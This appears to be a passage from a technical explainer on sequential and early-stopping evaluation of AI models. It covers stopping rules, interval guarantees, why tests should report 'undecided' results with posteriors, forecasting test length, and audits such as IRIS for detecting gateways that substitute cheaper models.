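Arviv and colleagues also ran a fixed test of 1,200 questions, which separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential test. This shows that 1,200 questions are too few for many pairs, but it is weak evidence about efficiency, because the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many. They acknowledge that the fixed test is more powerful when both use the same number of questions. They did not correct for comparing many models at once, so a ranking built from these comparisons would have a higher risk of error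 than the 5% for each pair.

### When the planned test was too large

Arviv and colleagues' best-known figure comes from stopping a test once the model's score was known to within 2.5 points either way, which took only 20% of the questions. This saves 80% of the questions only if the tester would otherwise have run the whole benchmark. A tester who wanted this precision could have drawn about 2,900 questions at random and obtained much the same result.

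The full benchmark is larger than most purposes require. After 8,000 questions the uncertainty was 1.45 points either way, and the remaining 6,400 reduced it only to 1.35. This is partly because all six datasets count equally towards the score, so the small, variable ones limit its precision. Planned tests can also be too small. To save money, testers often use 1,000 questions or fewer, which often leaves an uncertainty of more than 5.5 points either way.

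The savings that Pilditch reports for optstop, the UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool, also depend on the size of the planned test. The tool stops when the 97% credible interval, the range that holds 97% of the posterior probability, is narrower than a chosen width. It can stop sampling a single item, such as one exam question, or a group of items. In the main experiment, each evaluation ran 200 items ten times each, for 2,000 probes, and the target width was 5 points. Pilditch ran all the probes and recorded where the tool would have stopped.

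The nine settings combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. The tool would have removed between 57% and 97% of the probes, and 81% on average. It would have saved 59–84% with pass-or-fail scores. The smallest of these savings was for GPT-4o on a set of difficult science questions, where it was right about half the time, and the largest was for an older model that solved about 5% of a set of mathematics problems. Continuous scores would have saved 93–97%, because each one carries more information than a pass or a failure. The shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

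Pilditch also checked what would have happened without the tool. At the points where it stopped, plain averages of the same number of probes, taken in 100 random orders, were within 1.7 points of the full result for pass-or-fail scores and within 0.3 points for continuous ones. A fixed test of the same size would therefore have been about as accurate. The tool's advantage is that the tester does not have to know the right size beforehand. The nine settings needed between 54 and 857 probes. A tester who had known this could have run 857 in every setting and met all nine targets. Compared with that baseline, the average saving falls from 81% to roughly 56%.

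A tester can also increase the saving by accepting a less precise result. On three benchmarks with 1,500 planned probes in total, widening the target from 5 points to 20 raised the saving from 60% to 92%. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces the tool, notes that smaller evaluations may save less. A percentage saved therefore means little without the target width and the size of the planned test. *Optimal stopping* suggests that testers first run the tool on a finished evaluation to see how much their own design could save.

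The saving that Kher and colleagues measured is closer to a gain in efficiency, because both of their methods had to reach the same accuracy.

### How accurate are the early estimates?

Agreement with the full run does not show that the interval contains the true rate, because both use the same items. In a simulation with known rates, Pilditch found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

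A likely reason is that the interval is for the average over the items tested, while the true rate in the simulation was the average over all items of that kind. In the simulated data, the choice of items contributed as much variation as the randomness of the runs. An interval that accounts only for the randomness of the runs would contain the true rate about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found. A tester who wants to generalise to new items has to test more items, because running the same ones more often would not solve this problem.

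Early stopping is also risky when a model rarely succeeds. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 100, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 probes will include no success. The estimate will then be close to zero and look precise. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target.

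Pilditch tested this safeguard on 2,000 simulated probes, of which 0.65% were successes. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 probes and estimated a success rate of 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, the tool stopped after 910 probes and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying by ten or more took 1,590 to 1,920 probes for little further gain. But the simulation applied the safeguard whenever the estimate was below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so the default setting might not have prevented the early stop.

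The safeguard also does nothing when the success rate is close to 100%. In a test of refusals, the rare event that matters is a harmful answer, so the tester should count harmful answers as successes.

### What it costs to be able to stop at any time

*CELEUS* (2026) describes a precision-based method for estimating a model's average score on a large pool of questions. Testing stops when the interval for that score is 5 points wide. The interval is built from e-processes, so its error guarantee holds however often the tester checks it.

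The method tries to check the most informative answers first. It uses the model's uncertainty to predict how likely each answer is to be wrong, then favours questions where that prediction looks doubtful, such as when the model was confident but a smaller model gave a different answer. A correction for the unequal chances of selection keeps the estimate unbiased.

The experiments covered three sets of questions and six pairings of a tested model with a smaller one. The baseline was a simpler method, also based on e-processes, that picks questions at random. These are the median numbers of answers checked before the interval was narrow enough:

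| Questions | Size of pool | Simpler method | New method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

A version that used no predictions and picked questions at random still saved 37–46%, so more than half of the saving came from other parts of the method. In a separate simulation, the final interval missed the true value 2.1% of the time, within the permitted 5%. An earlier method called Cer-Eval, which also stops at a target width, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval groups questions using the answers it has already checked, and its guarantee does not account for this.

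Both methods in the table had to reach the same width, so these savings do not come from planning a larger sample than necessary. But a tester who knows the target width in advance could check fewer answers by using a fixed sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for scores between 0 and 1, 2,952 randomly chosen answers are enough for a 95% interval 5 points wide, whatever the model's error rate. The new method needed more than that on each of the three sets. *CELEUS* notes that its intervals may be wider than those designed for a fixed sample size, but they remain valid if the tester stops at any point or changes the target partway through.

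The sequential method does better when the scores vary little and the tester does not know this beforehand. On a set of 99,442 prompts intended to provoke toxic text, the tested model's average toxicity was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test stopped after 529 scores, far fewer than 2,952. It was also 29% fewer than the simpler sequential method needed. The 29% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose one of the method's settings after trying five values on the same prompts.

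These savings are in checking answers, not in running the model, because the method needs the model's output for every question in the pool before it starts. It is most useful when checking answers is expensive, such as when human experts have to judge each one. It would not help a tester whose main expense is running an AI agent for several hours per task.

### When the target is never reached

The methods differ in what they return when the condition for stopping early is never met:

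| Test | Stops early when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural shift | the e-process reaches 20 | reaches the cap without detecting a change |
| Comparison of two models | the difference is significant or the models are equivalent | uses the whole benchmark and leaves the pair unranked |
| optstop | the interval is narrow enough or has stopped narrowing | runs every planned probe and returns a wider interval |
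| Interval for a pool of questions | the interval reaches the target width | checks the whole pool and reports that it missed the target |

An interval that misses its target width may still be precise enough for some purposes, such as when the tester wanted 5 points and got 7. The shift test has no such partial result, because it can only confirm a change. For the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, about one test in five had not detected the change after 2,000 prompts, and it would have been wrong to conclude from any of these tests that the model was unchanged.

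With optstop, it also matters which rule ended the run. AISI explains that a group too noisy to meet either rule runs to its full planned budget, so the tool saves no probes on the most difficult groups. But the second rule ends a run once the interval has stopped narrowing, which can happen while the interval is still wide. Pilditch tested this rule on simulated scores, set to be 100 times easier to meet than the default. The runs stopped after 19–25% of the planned probes whether the requested width was 5 points or half a point. At the default setting, the rule would not have ended any of the nine main evaluations. The tool records the reason for every stop, and a tester should report it along with the estimate.

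If the pool of questions is too small, a test can miss its target even after checking every answer. The method in *CELEUS* widens its interval to allow for the difference between the pool and the wider population it came from, and this allowance depends only on the size of the pool. With the settings used in the experiments, the allowance alone is wider than the 5-point target for pools of fewer than about 3,500 questions.

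## Why report "undecided" instead of the likelier answer?

When a test reaches its cap without meeting the threshold, one hypothesis usually still has a higher posterior probability than the other. The tester can declare that hypothesis, which is a forced choice, or report the result as undecided. A forced choice always gives an answer, but that answer is wrong far more often than the threshold allows.

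### Three hits in twenty runs

Suppose the tester in the citation example can afford only 20 runs, and the model invents citations in runs 3, 9 and 15. The log-odds of the 30% hypothesis reach 0.60 after the first hit, then drift down because the clean runs between hits outweigh them. They end at −0.98, well short of the −2.94 needed to declare 10%. The final odds come from three hits and 17 clean runs:

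odds of 30% = 3³ × (0.70/0.90)¹⁷ = 0.377

The probability of the 30% hypothesis is therefore 0.377/1.377, or 0.27, and that of the 10% hypothesis is 0.73. A tester who declared the rate to be 10%, or told a customer that it was not 30%, would have a 27% chance of being wrong after promising an error rate of at most 5%. Eight more clean runs would have been enough for the 10% hypothesis to reach its threshold, but the chance of getting them was only about one in three.

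Other tests with this cap end with two, four or five hits, which give the 30% hypothesis a posterior of 0.09, 0.59 or 0.85. With fewer hits the tester has already declared 10%, and with more the tester has declared 30%. Counting every possible sequence of 20 runs gives these results over many tests:

| True rate | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong if the tester forces a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
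| 10% | 48% | 2% | 49% | 13% |
| 30% | 63% | 2% | 35% | 11% |

In 1,000 such tests, half on models with each rate, about 580 reach the threshold, and 23 of those decisions (4%) are wrong. If the tester forces a choice in the other 420, about 98 of those choices (23%) are wrong. Unless the tester marks the forced choices, readers cannot tell them from the more reliable decisions.

Forcing the choice also loses most of the protection against error that the threshold was meant to provide. A tester who ran the prompt 20 times, and concluded that the rate was 30% after four or more hits, would be wrong about 13% of the time at the lower rate and 11% at the higher one. The sequential test with forced choices saves some runs but has the same error rates.

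### Where the guarantee ends

Wald's limit on errors and the average limit for posteriors, both explained earlier, are guarantees only for declarations that reach the threshold. The sequence with three hits does not reach it. That sequence is only 2.7 times as probable at 10% as at 30%, while Wald's limit requires it to be 19 times as probable. The likelier hypothesis therefore has a posterior of 0.73, below the required 0.95.

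A forced choice is legitimate if the tester has planned for it. The fixed test of 41 runs described earlier always ends in a decision, and the tester chose its length so that both error probabilities stay within 5%. A tester who needs an answer every time can also use a capped test, by calculating its error rates with the forced choices included and raising the cap until those rates are low enough. It is a mistake to quote a 5% error rate for a test whose forced choices raise it to 13%.

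### When silence is evidence

Instead of declaring 10%, a tester might report that the test "found no evidence" of the higher rate. Many readers will take this to mean that the higher rate is absent. How much they should believe that depends on how likely the test was to detect the higher rate if it were the true rate.

With a cap of 20 runs, the test gives an answer of 30% in 63% of cases if that is the true rate, and in 2% if the true rate is 10%. Someone who knows only that the test did not give that answer should lower the probability of a 30% rate from 0.50 to 0.27. With a cap of four runs, the test would detect a 30% rate only 8% of the time, so the same result would lower the probability only to 0.48. To lower it to 0.05, the test would need to detect a 30% rate about 95% of the time.

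The word "undecided" alone is also a poor summary. If a reader knows only that the test with 20 runs ended undecided, the probability of the 30% hypothesis is 0.41, but the posterior from the full results could be as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.85.

### Does "undecided" waste evidence?

One argument for forced choice is that it gives the right answer in 87% to 89% of tests, compared with 48% to 63% when the tester reports only results that reached the threshold. On this view, withholding the likelier answer discards information the tester has already collected.

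The objection is sound if the report contains only the word "undecided", but not if the tester publishes the posterior beside it. A reader who must act at once can then pick the likelier hypothesis, or choose differently if one error matters more than the other. For example, if missing the higher rate would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reader should act as if the rate were 30% whenever the probability of that rate is above 1/11, or about 0.09. At a probability of 0.27, this reader should act on the less likely hypothesis.

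A report that gives only "10%" would lead the same reader to the wrong action. The reader also couldn't detect the problem, because the report would look the same whether the probability was 0.73 or 0.95. A reader can turn a posterior into a forced choice but can't recover the posterior from that choice.

### Indifferent or undecided

Engineers who use statistical model checking to test software and hardware have faced the same choice. They simulate a system with random behaviour many times to find out whether the probability of some event is above a limit. As with any single limit, the number of runs needed grows without bound as the probability approaches it.

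*Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes the usual solution, an indifference region around the limit within which the engineer accepts either answer. The two rates in the citation example, 10% and 30%, define such a region around a limit of 20%. If the true rate is 20%, the capped test returns the answer 30% in 25% of cases, returns 10% in 12%, and ends undecided in the other 63%. Neither answer counts as an error, because the true rate lies inside the region.

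That is reasonable if the user has no preference between the answers, but not if 20% is a limit in a contract and one side must pay when a model exceeds it. Earlier statistical methods could bound the probability of error only outside the indifference region. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (Younes, 2006) introduced a method that bounds it in all cases by sometimes reporting an undecided result.

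A tester can get a similar guarantee with the betting method described earlier. One gambler bets against the hypothesis that the rate is at most 20%, and another bets against the hypothesis that it is higher. The tester declares a result only when one of them has turned one unit into 20, which keeps the chance of a wrong declaration to at most 5% whatever the true rate is. Suppose the first bets as if the rate were 30% and the second as if it were 10%. After three hits in 20 runs, they have 0.35 and 0.93 units, so the result is undecided. If the model's true rate is very close to 20%, the result may still be undecided when the budget runs out, however large the budget is.

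### "No difference" as a finding

A tester may also want to conclude that a rate is close enough to some target, or that two models are equally good. Either conclusion needs its own evidence, and a test that can only confirm a difference, such as the behavioural shift test of Richter and colleagues, cannot provide it.

Kazin's coin test can supply it, because the coin counts as fair only if its whole 95% interval lies between 45% and 55%. Kazin compared three stopping rules on 5,000 simulated sequences from a fair coin, with a cap of 1,500 flips:

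| Stop when the interval is | Median flips | Inconclusive | Fair coin wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| entirely inside or outside the limits | 521 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| at most 8 points wide | 599 | 62.1% | 0% |
| both | 627 | 2.2% | 0% |

The rule based on width alone was so often inconclusive because an interval 8 points wide fits between limits 10 points apart only if its centre is within one point of 50%. At about 600 flips, chance usually moves the estimate further than that. Requiring a verdict as well as a narrow interval before stopping removed nearly all the inconclusive results, and the median test needed only 5% more flips.

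These simulations also give some support to forced choice. When Kazin classified a fair coin's inconclusive tests by whether the observed rate of heads was within the limits, the width rule was right 98.5% of the time. But a fair coin is the easiest case because its rate is in the middle of the accepted range, and a tester does not know the rate beforehand. Forced choices were least accurate under all three rules when the true rate was 55%, at the edge of the range. There, the combined rule reached a verdict in only 19% of tests and wrongly rejected the coin in about 10%, so its error rate of zero applies well inside the range but not at the edge.

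A company that updates a model faces a three-way version of this question, since accuracy may have improved, worsened or hardly changed. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, propose a method called SOLD for deciding among these. For each prompt in a fixed pool, the score is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score, θ, is the change in accuracy, and the company chooses a tolerance, δ. Four bets run on the same human-labelled answers:

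| Declaration | Hypotheses the bets must reject |
|---|---|
| Improved | θ ≤ δ |
| Worsened | θ ≥ −δ |
| Negligible change | θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ |

The company rejects a hypothesis when the bet against it has turned one unit into 40. The threshold is 40 rather than 20 because there are always two true hypotheses whose rejection could lead to a wrong declaration. For example, if accuracy has improved by more than the tolerance, the company can make a wrong declaration only by rejecting θ ≥ −δ or θ ≥ δ. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being rejected, so the total risk is at most 5%.

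The company can stop labelling at any time without reaching a decision, and the 5% limit still holds. "Negligible" means that the company has ruled out a change larger than the tolerance in either direction, while "undecided" means that it has not yet ruled out enough to reach a decision. An undecided result can occur only if the company stops before labelling every prompt on which the versions might differ, because labelling them all would give the exact change.

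SOLD also reduces the number of labels by using a language model as a judge, whose predictions help to estimate the change and to choose which prompts a person should label next. Choosing prompts at random without a judge needed 2.4 times as many labels on average for a set of question-answering systems, and 5.4 times as many for models tested on academic questions. No method made a wrong decision in the 28,800 replays of these two datasets. In simulations where the change exactly equalled the tolerance, SOLD was wrong once in 5,000 runs, but most of those runs labelled every relevant prompt, which gave the answer directly.

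### Refusing before the budget runs out

The rules described so far return "undecided" only after the probe budget runs out. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to predict during the test whether the remaining budget could be enough to reach a decision. They apply this to self-consistency, the method of sampling a model repeatedly and keeping its most common answer.

The difficulty depends on the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most common answers. If they are 60% and 20%, the gap is 0.4 and a few answers will probably reveal the leader. BARS estimates the gap after each answer and subtracts a margin of error. It can then produce three kinds of output:

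- An early answer, if the gap is clearly above a set minimum. BARS continues until the model has given the same answer several times in a row, then returns the most common answer overall. It calculates the required length of the streak from the error target.
- A vote, if the gap is still unclear after a set number of answers but the remaining budget appears sufficient. BARS spends all of it and returns the most common answer.
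- A refusal, "infeasible within budget", if the remaining budget appears too small.

To choose between a vote and a refusal, BARS checks whether

(K − 1) × e^(−N × d²/2) ≤ p*

where K is the number of possible answers, N is the number of draws left, d is the estimated gap minus its margin of error, and p* is the error target. With ten possible answers and a 5% target, a gap of at least 0.3 requires 116 more draws. A gap of at least 0.1 requires 1,039.

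#### What the bounds cover

Liu and colleagues prove a bound for a cautious version of the method, which they call the certified mode. In this mode, the probability that BARS gives an answer other than the model's most common one is at most p* + δ, where δ is the chance that the margin of error ever fails. If p* and δ are both 5%, the bound is 10%.

The 10% bound applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those that BARS refuses. If BARS answered only one question in five, half of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the bound. People who receive only the answers would care more about the error rate among those answers, which the theorem does not limit to 10%.

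The other bound concerns needless refusals, in which BARS refuses a question that a vote with the remaining budget could have settled. The probability of a needless refusal is at most δ + B, where B is the probability that one occurs while the margin of error holds. B is therefore most of the quantity that the bound is supposed to limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that B has no general upper limit, and they measure it with simulations.

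The simulations show that it can be very large. Liu and colleagues ran the certified mode and a less cautious practical mode 300 times at each of five gaps, with ten possible answers and a budget of 1,000 draws:

| Gap | Certified: answered | Certified: average draws | Practical: answered | Practical: average draws | Practical: wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 250 | 18% | 215 | 31% |
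| 0.1 | 0% | 250 | 26% | 212 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 250 | 73% | 152 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 275 | 100% | 40 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 997 | 100% | 14 | 0% |

At a gap of 0.4, the certified mode returned "undecided" 97% of the time. A vote using the 750 remaining draws would easily have met the 5% target, so nearly all of those undecided results were unnecessary. The certified mode made no errors at any gap, but it gave hardly any answers except at the largest one.

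Two kinds of caution cause this. The formula for the certified margin requires about 1,960 draws to confirm a gap of 0.4 and 21,800 to confirm a gap of 0.2. The certified mode also sets the required streak length using the worst plausible distribution of answers. Without that assumption, the average number of draws at a gap of 0.8 fell from 997 to 90, still with no errors.

The practical mode drops that assumption and uses a margin of two standard errors, which is not adjusted for checking after every draw. It therefore has no proven error limit, for the same reason that repeated checks invalidate a p-value. At a gap of 0.05, it returned "undecided" most of the time, but 31% of the answers it did give were wrong. In a related simulation, a plain vote of 200 draws was wrong 21% to 33% of the time at gaps of 0.05 or less. On the hardest questions, reporting "undecided" reduced the number of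 wrong answers but did not make the remaining answers more reliable.

#### Results on mathematics questions

Liu and colleagues then tested the practical mode on 80 questions from GSM8K, the arithmetic set, and 80 from MATH, which is harder. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and allowed up to 16 answers per question.

On GSM8K, BARS answered 65 of the 80 questions and got 61 right, or 93.8%. A vote of all 16 answers on every question was right 88.8% of the time. On MATH, BARS answered 40 of the 80 and got 33 right, or 82.5%, compared with 73.8% for the vote. The confidence intervals overlap on both sets, so 80 questions per set are too few to establish that accuracy was higher on the questions BARS answered.

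The vote would have been right on 10 of the 15 questions that BARS refused on GSM8K and on 26 of the 40 it refused on MATH. The paper's summary describes the refused MATH questions as ones the model cannot solve, which does not fit these figures. Refusal separated the stronger answers from the weaker ones, but about two thirds of the weaker ones were correct. BARS could have returned the leading answer and its share of the votes with each refusal. Users willing to take the risk would then have had those 36 correct answers, and other users would still have been warned.

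A user who needs an answer to every question would do worse with BARS. If each refusal counts as an error, its accuracy falls to 76.2% on GSM8K and 41.2% on MATH.

The error target in these tests was 2%, but 17.5% of the answers on MATH were wrong, because the target covers only whether BARS has found the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

BARS used an average of 6.2 answers per GSM8K question, 22% fewer than a fixed vote of eight. But an older rule that stops when a few successive answers agree matched the accuracy of the fixed vote with an average of only 2.8. The ability of BARS to refuse is therefore a stronger reason to use it than its savings. BARS produced only two of its three possible outputs in the experiments, because no question met the conditions for a vote using the remaining budget. With 16 answers and a 2% target, even a vote between two possible answers requires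 a gap of at least 0.7, and a question with a gap that large would usually have qualified for an early answer.

### Undecided is not a pass

An undecided result becomes misleading when someone counts it as a good result. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) forbids this in audits of record systems. The audit checks whether a system treats two records as the same thing whenever they are the same under its own stated rules. For instance, a database of regulations might fail by giving a rule a new identifier whenever an editor rewords a sentence.

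The audit can return pass, fail or indeterminate. The verdict is indeterminate when the auditor cannot establish something the comparison needs, such as which part of the software assigns the identifiers. Case treats an indeterminate verdict as equivalent to no examination, so nobody can cite it as evidence that the system follows its rules. Privacy, security and trade secrets often prevent a full examination, and without this rule an operator could present a system that nobody can inspect as one that conforms.

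The comparison between Case's audit and a statistical test is imperfect because the audit involves no sampling. Three hits in twenty runs are some evidence, since they lower the probability of the higher rate from 0.50 to 0.27. But the rule works well for claims about whether a model has passed. Suppose a regulator treated undecided results as passes and accepted any model that the citation test had not shown to have the 30% rate. Companies would then have a reason to test less, and one could guarantee acceptance by capping the test at two runs, because no result from two runs can reach the threshold.

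An undecided result is not a failure. If testers stopped at 20 runs, a regulator who treated undecided results as failures would reject about half of the models with a 10% rate.

### What to put in the report

For the citation test, a complete report would fit in a few lines:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Undecided between 10% and 30% |
| Posterior | 0.73 for 10%, 0.27 for 30% |
| Prior | 0.50 for each |
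| Threshold | 0.95 for either rate |
| Probes used | 20, of which 3 were hits |
| Cap | 20 |
| Reason for stopping | Reached the cap |

Reporting the prior lets readers separate the tester's assumptions from the evidence. With equal priors, a posterior of 0.27 for the higher rate means that the runs favour the 10% rate by a factor of 2.7. A reader who thought beforehand that only one model in ten had the higher rate can multiply that factor by prior odds of 9 to 1, which gives the 10% rate a probability of 0.96. That is above the threshold, but the reader can see that most of the confidence comes from the prior.

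Comparing the posterior with the threshold shows how far the test was from a decision. With a threshold of 0.95, posteriors of 0.94 and 0.55 are both undecided, but a few more runs might settle the first. Readers can also use the number of hits to test other hypotheses. For example, three hits in 20 runs are more probable at a rate of 15% than at either of the rates in the test.

The report lists the cap and the number of probes used separately because they can differ. A tester might plan 200 runs and lose access to the model after 20. The posterior would be the same as in the table, but the full 200 runs would have had a much better chance of reaching a decision. With both numbers, the reader can see that the planned test was not completed. If the report gave only the cap, the reader might conclude that 200 runs had failed to separate the rates.

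A tester should therefore give a specific reason for stopping, such as "reached the cap", "lost access to the model" or, for a method like BARS, "remaining budget judged too small". The tester should also state how likely the plan was, from the start, to reach a decision. Here that chance was about 50% if the true rate was 10% and 65% if it was 30%, so an undecided result was always likely.

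## What makes a test end undecided?

More probes will settle some undecided tests, but they are wasted if the fault lies in the hypotheses, the probes or the scoring. A tester who records the log-odds after every probe can often tell these causes apart:

| Cause | Path of the log-odds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cap too small | Drifts towards one bound and ends short of it | More probes |
| True rate between the hypotheses | Normal steps, no lasting drift | An intermediate hypothesis, or an estimate of the rate |
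| Probes that hardly distinguish the explanations | Nearly flat, with tiny steps | Different probes |
| True explanation missing from the list | Large steps that cancel out, or a quick rise to a wrong answer | A new hypothesis |
| Model changes during the test | Drifts one way, then the other | A fresh start after the change |
| Scorer makes mistakes | Drifts at an unexpected speed or in the wrong direction | Likelihoods that allow for the errors |
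| Behaviour differs between contexts | Long rises and falls if contexts come in blocks, otherwise no drift | A separate test for each context |

The results of a short test can be consistent with more than one rate. In the citation test that ended with three hits in 20 runs, a rate of 10% would have given two hits on average and a rate of 20% four. The cap on runs may have been too small, or the true rate may lie between 10% and 30%.

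### Was the cap large enough?

A tester can forecast the length of a test before running it:

average number of probes ≈ log-odds bound ÷ average evidence per probe

The average evidence per probe is the average change in the log-odds per probe when one of the hypotheses is true. For the citation test, the forecast is 2.94 ÷ 0.154, or 19 runs, if the rate is 30%, and 2.94 ÷ 0.116, or 25 runs, if it is 10%. Both are slightly above the earlier averages because this simpler formula leaves out tests that end at the wrong bound. If the priors are unequal, the distance from the starting log-odds to the bound replaces 2.94.

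*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the same theorem of Wald's to forecast how much text it takes to tell which of two language models predicts it better. Stepanov and Novikov (2026) provide a check on the formula in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, where they simulated measurements with an average of either 0 or 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement supplies 0.125 units of evidence on average, so the forecast is 23.6 measurements. The simulated tests took 24.2 and 24.4 on average.

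A cap equal to the average is still too small, because many tests run longer. Counting every possible sequence of scores in the citation test gives the share that would end undecided:

| Cap | True rate 10% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | 49% | 63% | 35% |
| 25 runs | 34% | 53% | 25% |
| 40 runs | 11% | 32% | 10% |
| 50 runs | 5% | 22% | 5% |

A cap of 50, twice the larger forecast, would settle about 95% of tests if either hypothesis is true. *AgentAssay* gives an example of a test that needed only more runs to reach a decision. An agent had to pass a task at least 85% of the time, but the first confidence interval for its pass rate began at 78.9%, so the verdict was inconclusive. With 200 runs and an observed rate of 90%, the interval began at 85.3% and the agent passed.

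### When neither rate is right

The middle column of the table falls much more slowly because the log-odds have almost no drift at a rate of 20%. In Stepanov and Novikov's simulation, tests took 42 measurements on average when the true value was halfway between the hypotheses, and the longest of 20,000 tests took 384. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) finds that for yes-or-no data with a true rate between the hypotheses, one test in a hundred can take at least three to five times as many observations as a fixed-size test.

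The 2-SPRT, which can shorten such tests, compares each hypothesis with a value between them. It stops when the evidence favours that value strongly enough over one hypothesis, and accepts the other. When Stepanov and Novikov set it to about the same error rates as the ordinary test, the longest test fell from 384 measurements to 77, while the average when one of the hypotheses was true rose from 24 to 27.

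The 2-SPRT makes an undecided result less likely but doesn't make the answer more useful. When the true value was halfway between the hypotheses, both tests accepted each hypothesis about half the time. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) points out that no such test gives a meaningful result if the true value belongs to neither hypothesis. The 2-SPRT is a good remedy only for a tester who would be satisfied with either answer.

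Other testers could add 20% as a third hypothesis, but by the same forecast, separating 20% from 30% takes more than 100 runs. Reporting an estimated range for the rate may take fewer. The same difficulty arises when comparing models. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), comparing nearly tied candidates may use almost the full budget.

### An audit that could not see a change of temperature

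A test can also run to its cap because each probe supplies hardly any evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, an audit of gateways. These services pass customers' requests on to AI models from many companies, and an operator could save money by sending some or all requests to a cheaper model than the customer chose. In IRIS, the auditor asks for short random strings, such as sixteen 0s and 1s. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and their biases differ, so a classifier can learn to recognise a model from its strings.

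One experiment used an e-process with a cap of 200 queries and a 5% limit on false alarms. The gateway was supposed to serve the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but 30% of the queries went to a substitute. The test stopped after an average of about 28 queries when the substitute was a different size of Qwen3 and about 68 when it was a distinct model. It detected each substitute in more than 99% of cases. When the substitute answered every query, the averages fell to 8 and 17.

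When the substitute was the same model at a different temperature, the test detected the change in only 0.95% of cases and otherwise ran to the cap. Zhang and colleagues call this the sequential counterpart of an indeterminate audit. A temperature change makes the model's preferences stronger or weaker but keeps them in the same order. The evidence per query therefore grows with the square of the change in 1/temperature, so halving a small change makes the test about four times as long. A different model has different preferences, which can be much easier to detect.

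Zhang and colleagues did not want to flag temperature changes, since these would not make the gateway more profitable. But the case shows that the meaning of an undecided result depends heavily on the question. The test also ran to the cap in 99.55% of cases when the gateway was honest, so reaching the cap gives almost no evidence about whether the temperature changed. It is strong evidence against a 30% share for either of the other two substitutes, because the test would have detected such a share more than 99% of the time.

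A better probe can help much more than a larger cap on queries. IRIS could not reliably separate models from the Qwen3 family even after 48 queries with a single random coin flip per query, but one query could be enough with longer random sequences.

### Forecasting from a pilot

The main version of IRIS sets the number of queries beforehand, using a pilot on known models. Zhang and colleagues measure how often the audit would rank an honest gateway as more suspicious than a dishonest one, with batches of up to four queries. They then extrapolate to find how many queries would reach the error rate they want. If the error is 50% without any queries and each query halves it, six queries bring it below 1%. As before, the number of queries is the evidence needed divided by the evidence per query.

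The predicted error was typically within about 20% of the actual error, though slightly too optimistic. Forecasts were much worse when the substitute answered only some of the queries. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 commercial models with the substitute answering 30% of queries. They aimed to detect at least 90% of cases but detected 73%, using 112 queries on average. Only 17.8% of the model pairs they had judged feasible reached the target. They set the thresholds and the number of queries from only about 33 responses per pair, which is too few for a reliable forecast. A tester with a small pilot should therefore set the cap well above the forecast.

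The pilot can also show that an audit is not worth starting. In a related experiment with 80 queries, Zhang and colleagues set aside 54 of the 272 pairs as indeterminate. Some of these pairs were closely related models. In others, the customer's chosen model produced strings so ordinary that a substitute's rarely stood out. BARS, described earlier, makes a similar forecast during the test when it refuses a question.

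### Can these probes support a diagnosis at all?

If two explanations predict the same results on every available probe, raising the cap on the number of probes cannot help the test distinguish them. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that when scores have the same distribution under both hypotheses, no test based on them can do better than random guessing.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) study a related problem in fast models that choose an AI agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. A model that chooses wrongly may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and made a bad decision. To tell which, they also ask the model factual questions about the situation, such as what the agent is carrying. If the model answers every question correctly but still chooses the wrong action, that suggests a bad decision.

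That diagnosis is justified only if the facts in the questions determine the right action. A tester checks this by grouping situations that have the same correct answers. Each group must have at least one action that is right in all of its situations. Suppose the agent needs a mug, which is in the cupboard in one situation and in the sink in another, and no question asks where it is. The correct answers are the same in both situations, but no action is right in both. A model could answer every question correctly and still go to the wrong place because it had misread the mug's location.

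Comparing the situations two at a time can miss that no action is right in all of them. If the right actions are "open" or "wait" in one situation, "wait" or "ask" in another, and "open" or "ask" in a third, every two situations share a right action, but no action is right in all three.

Li and colleagues created 1,200 situations that pass this check. In each, the model had to apply the first rule on a list whose condition was true, and the questions covered every fact the rules used. Two of the models answered at least 97% of these questions correctly but chose the right action only about 80% of the time. When they were given only the facts, without the history of the agent's actions, both chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The models could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when they had to do both at once.

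The diagnosis is less certain for situations taken from existing agent tasks. For the six most accurate models, 73–85% of wrong actions followed correct answers to every question, but some of those errors may involve facts the questions did not cover. A tester can list every possible situation in a small simulated world, but elsewhere, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the questions are sufficient.

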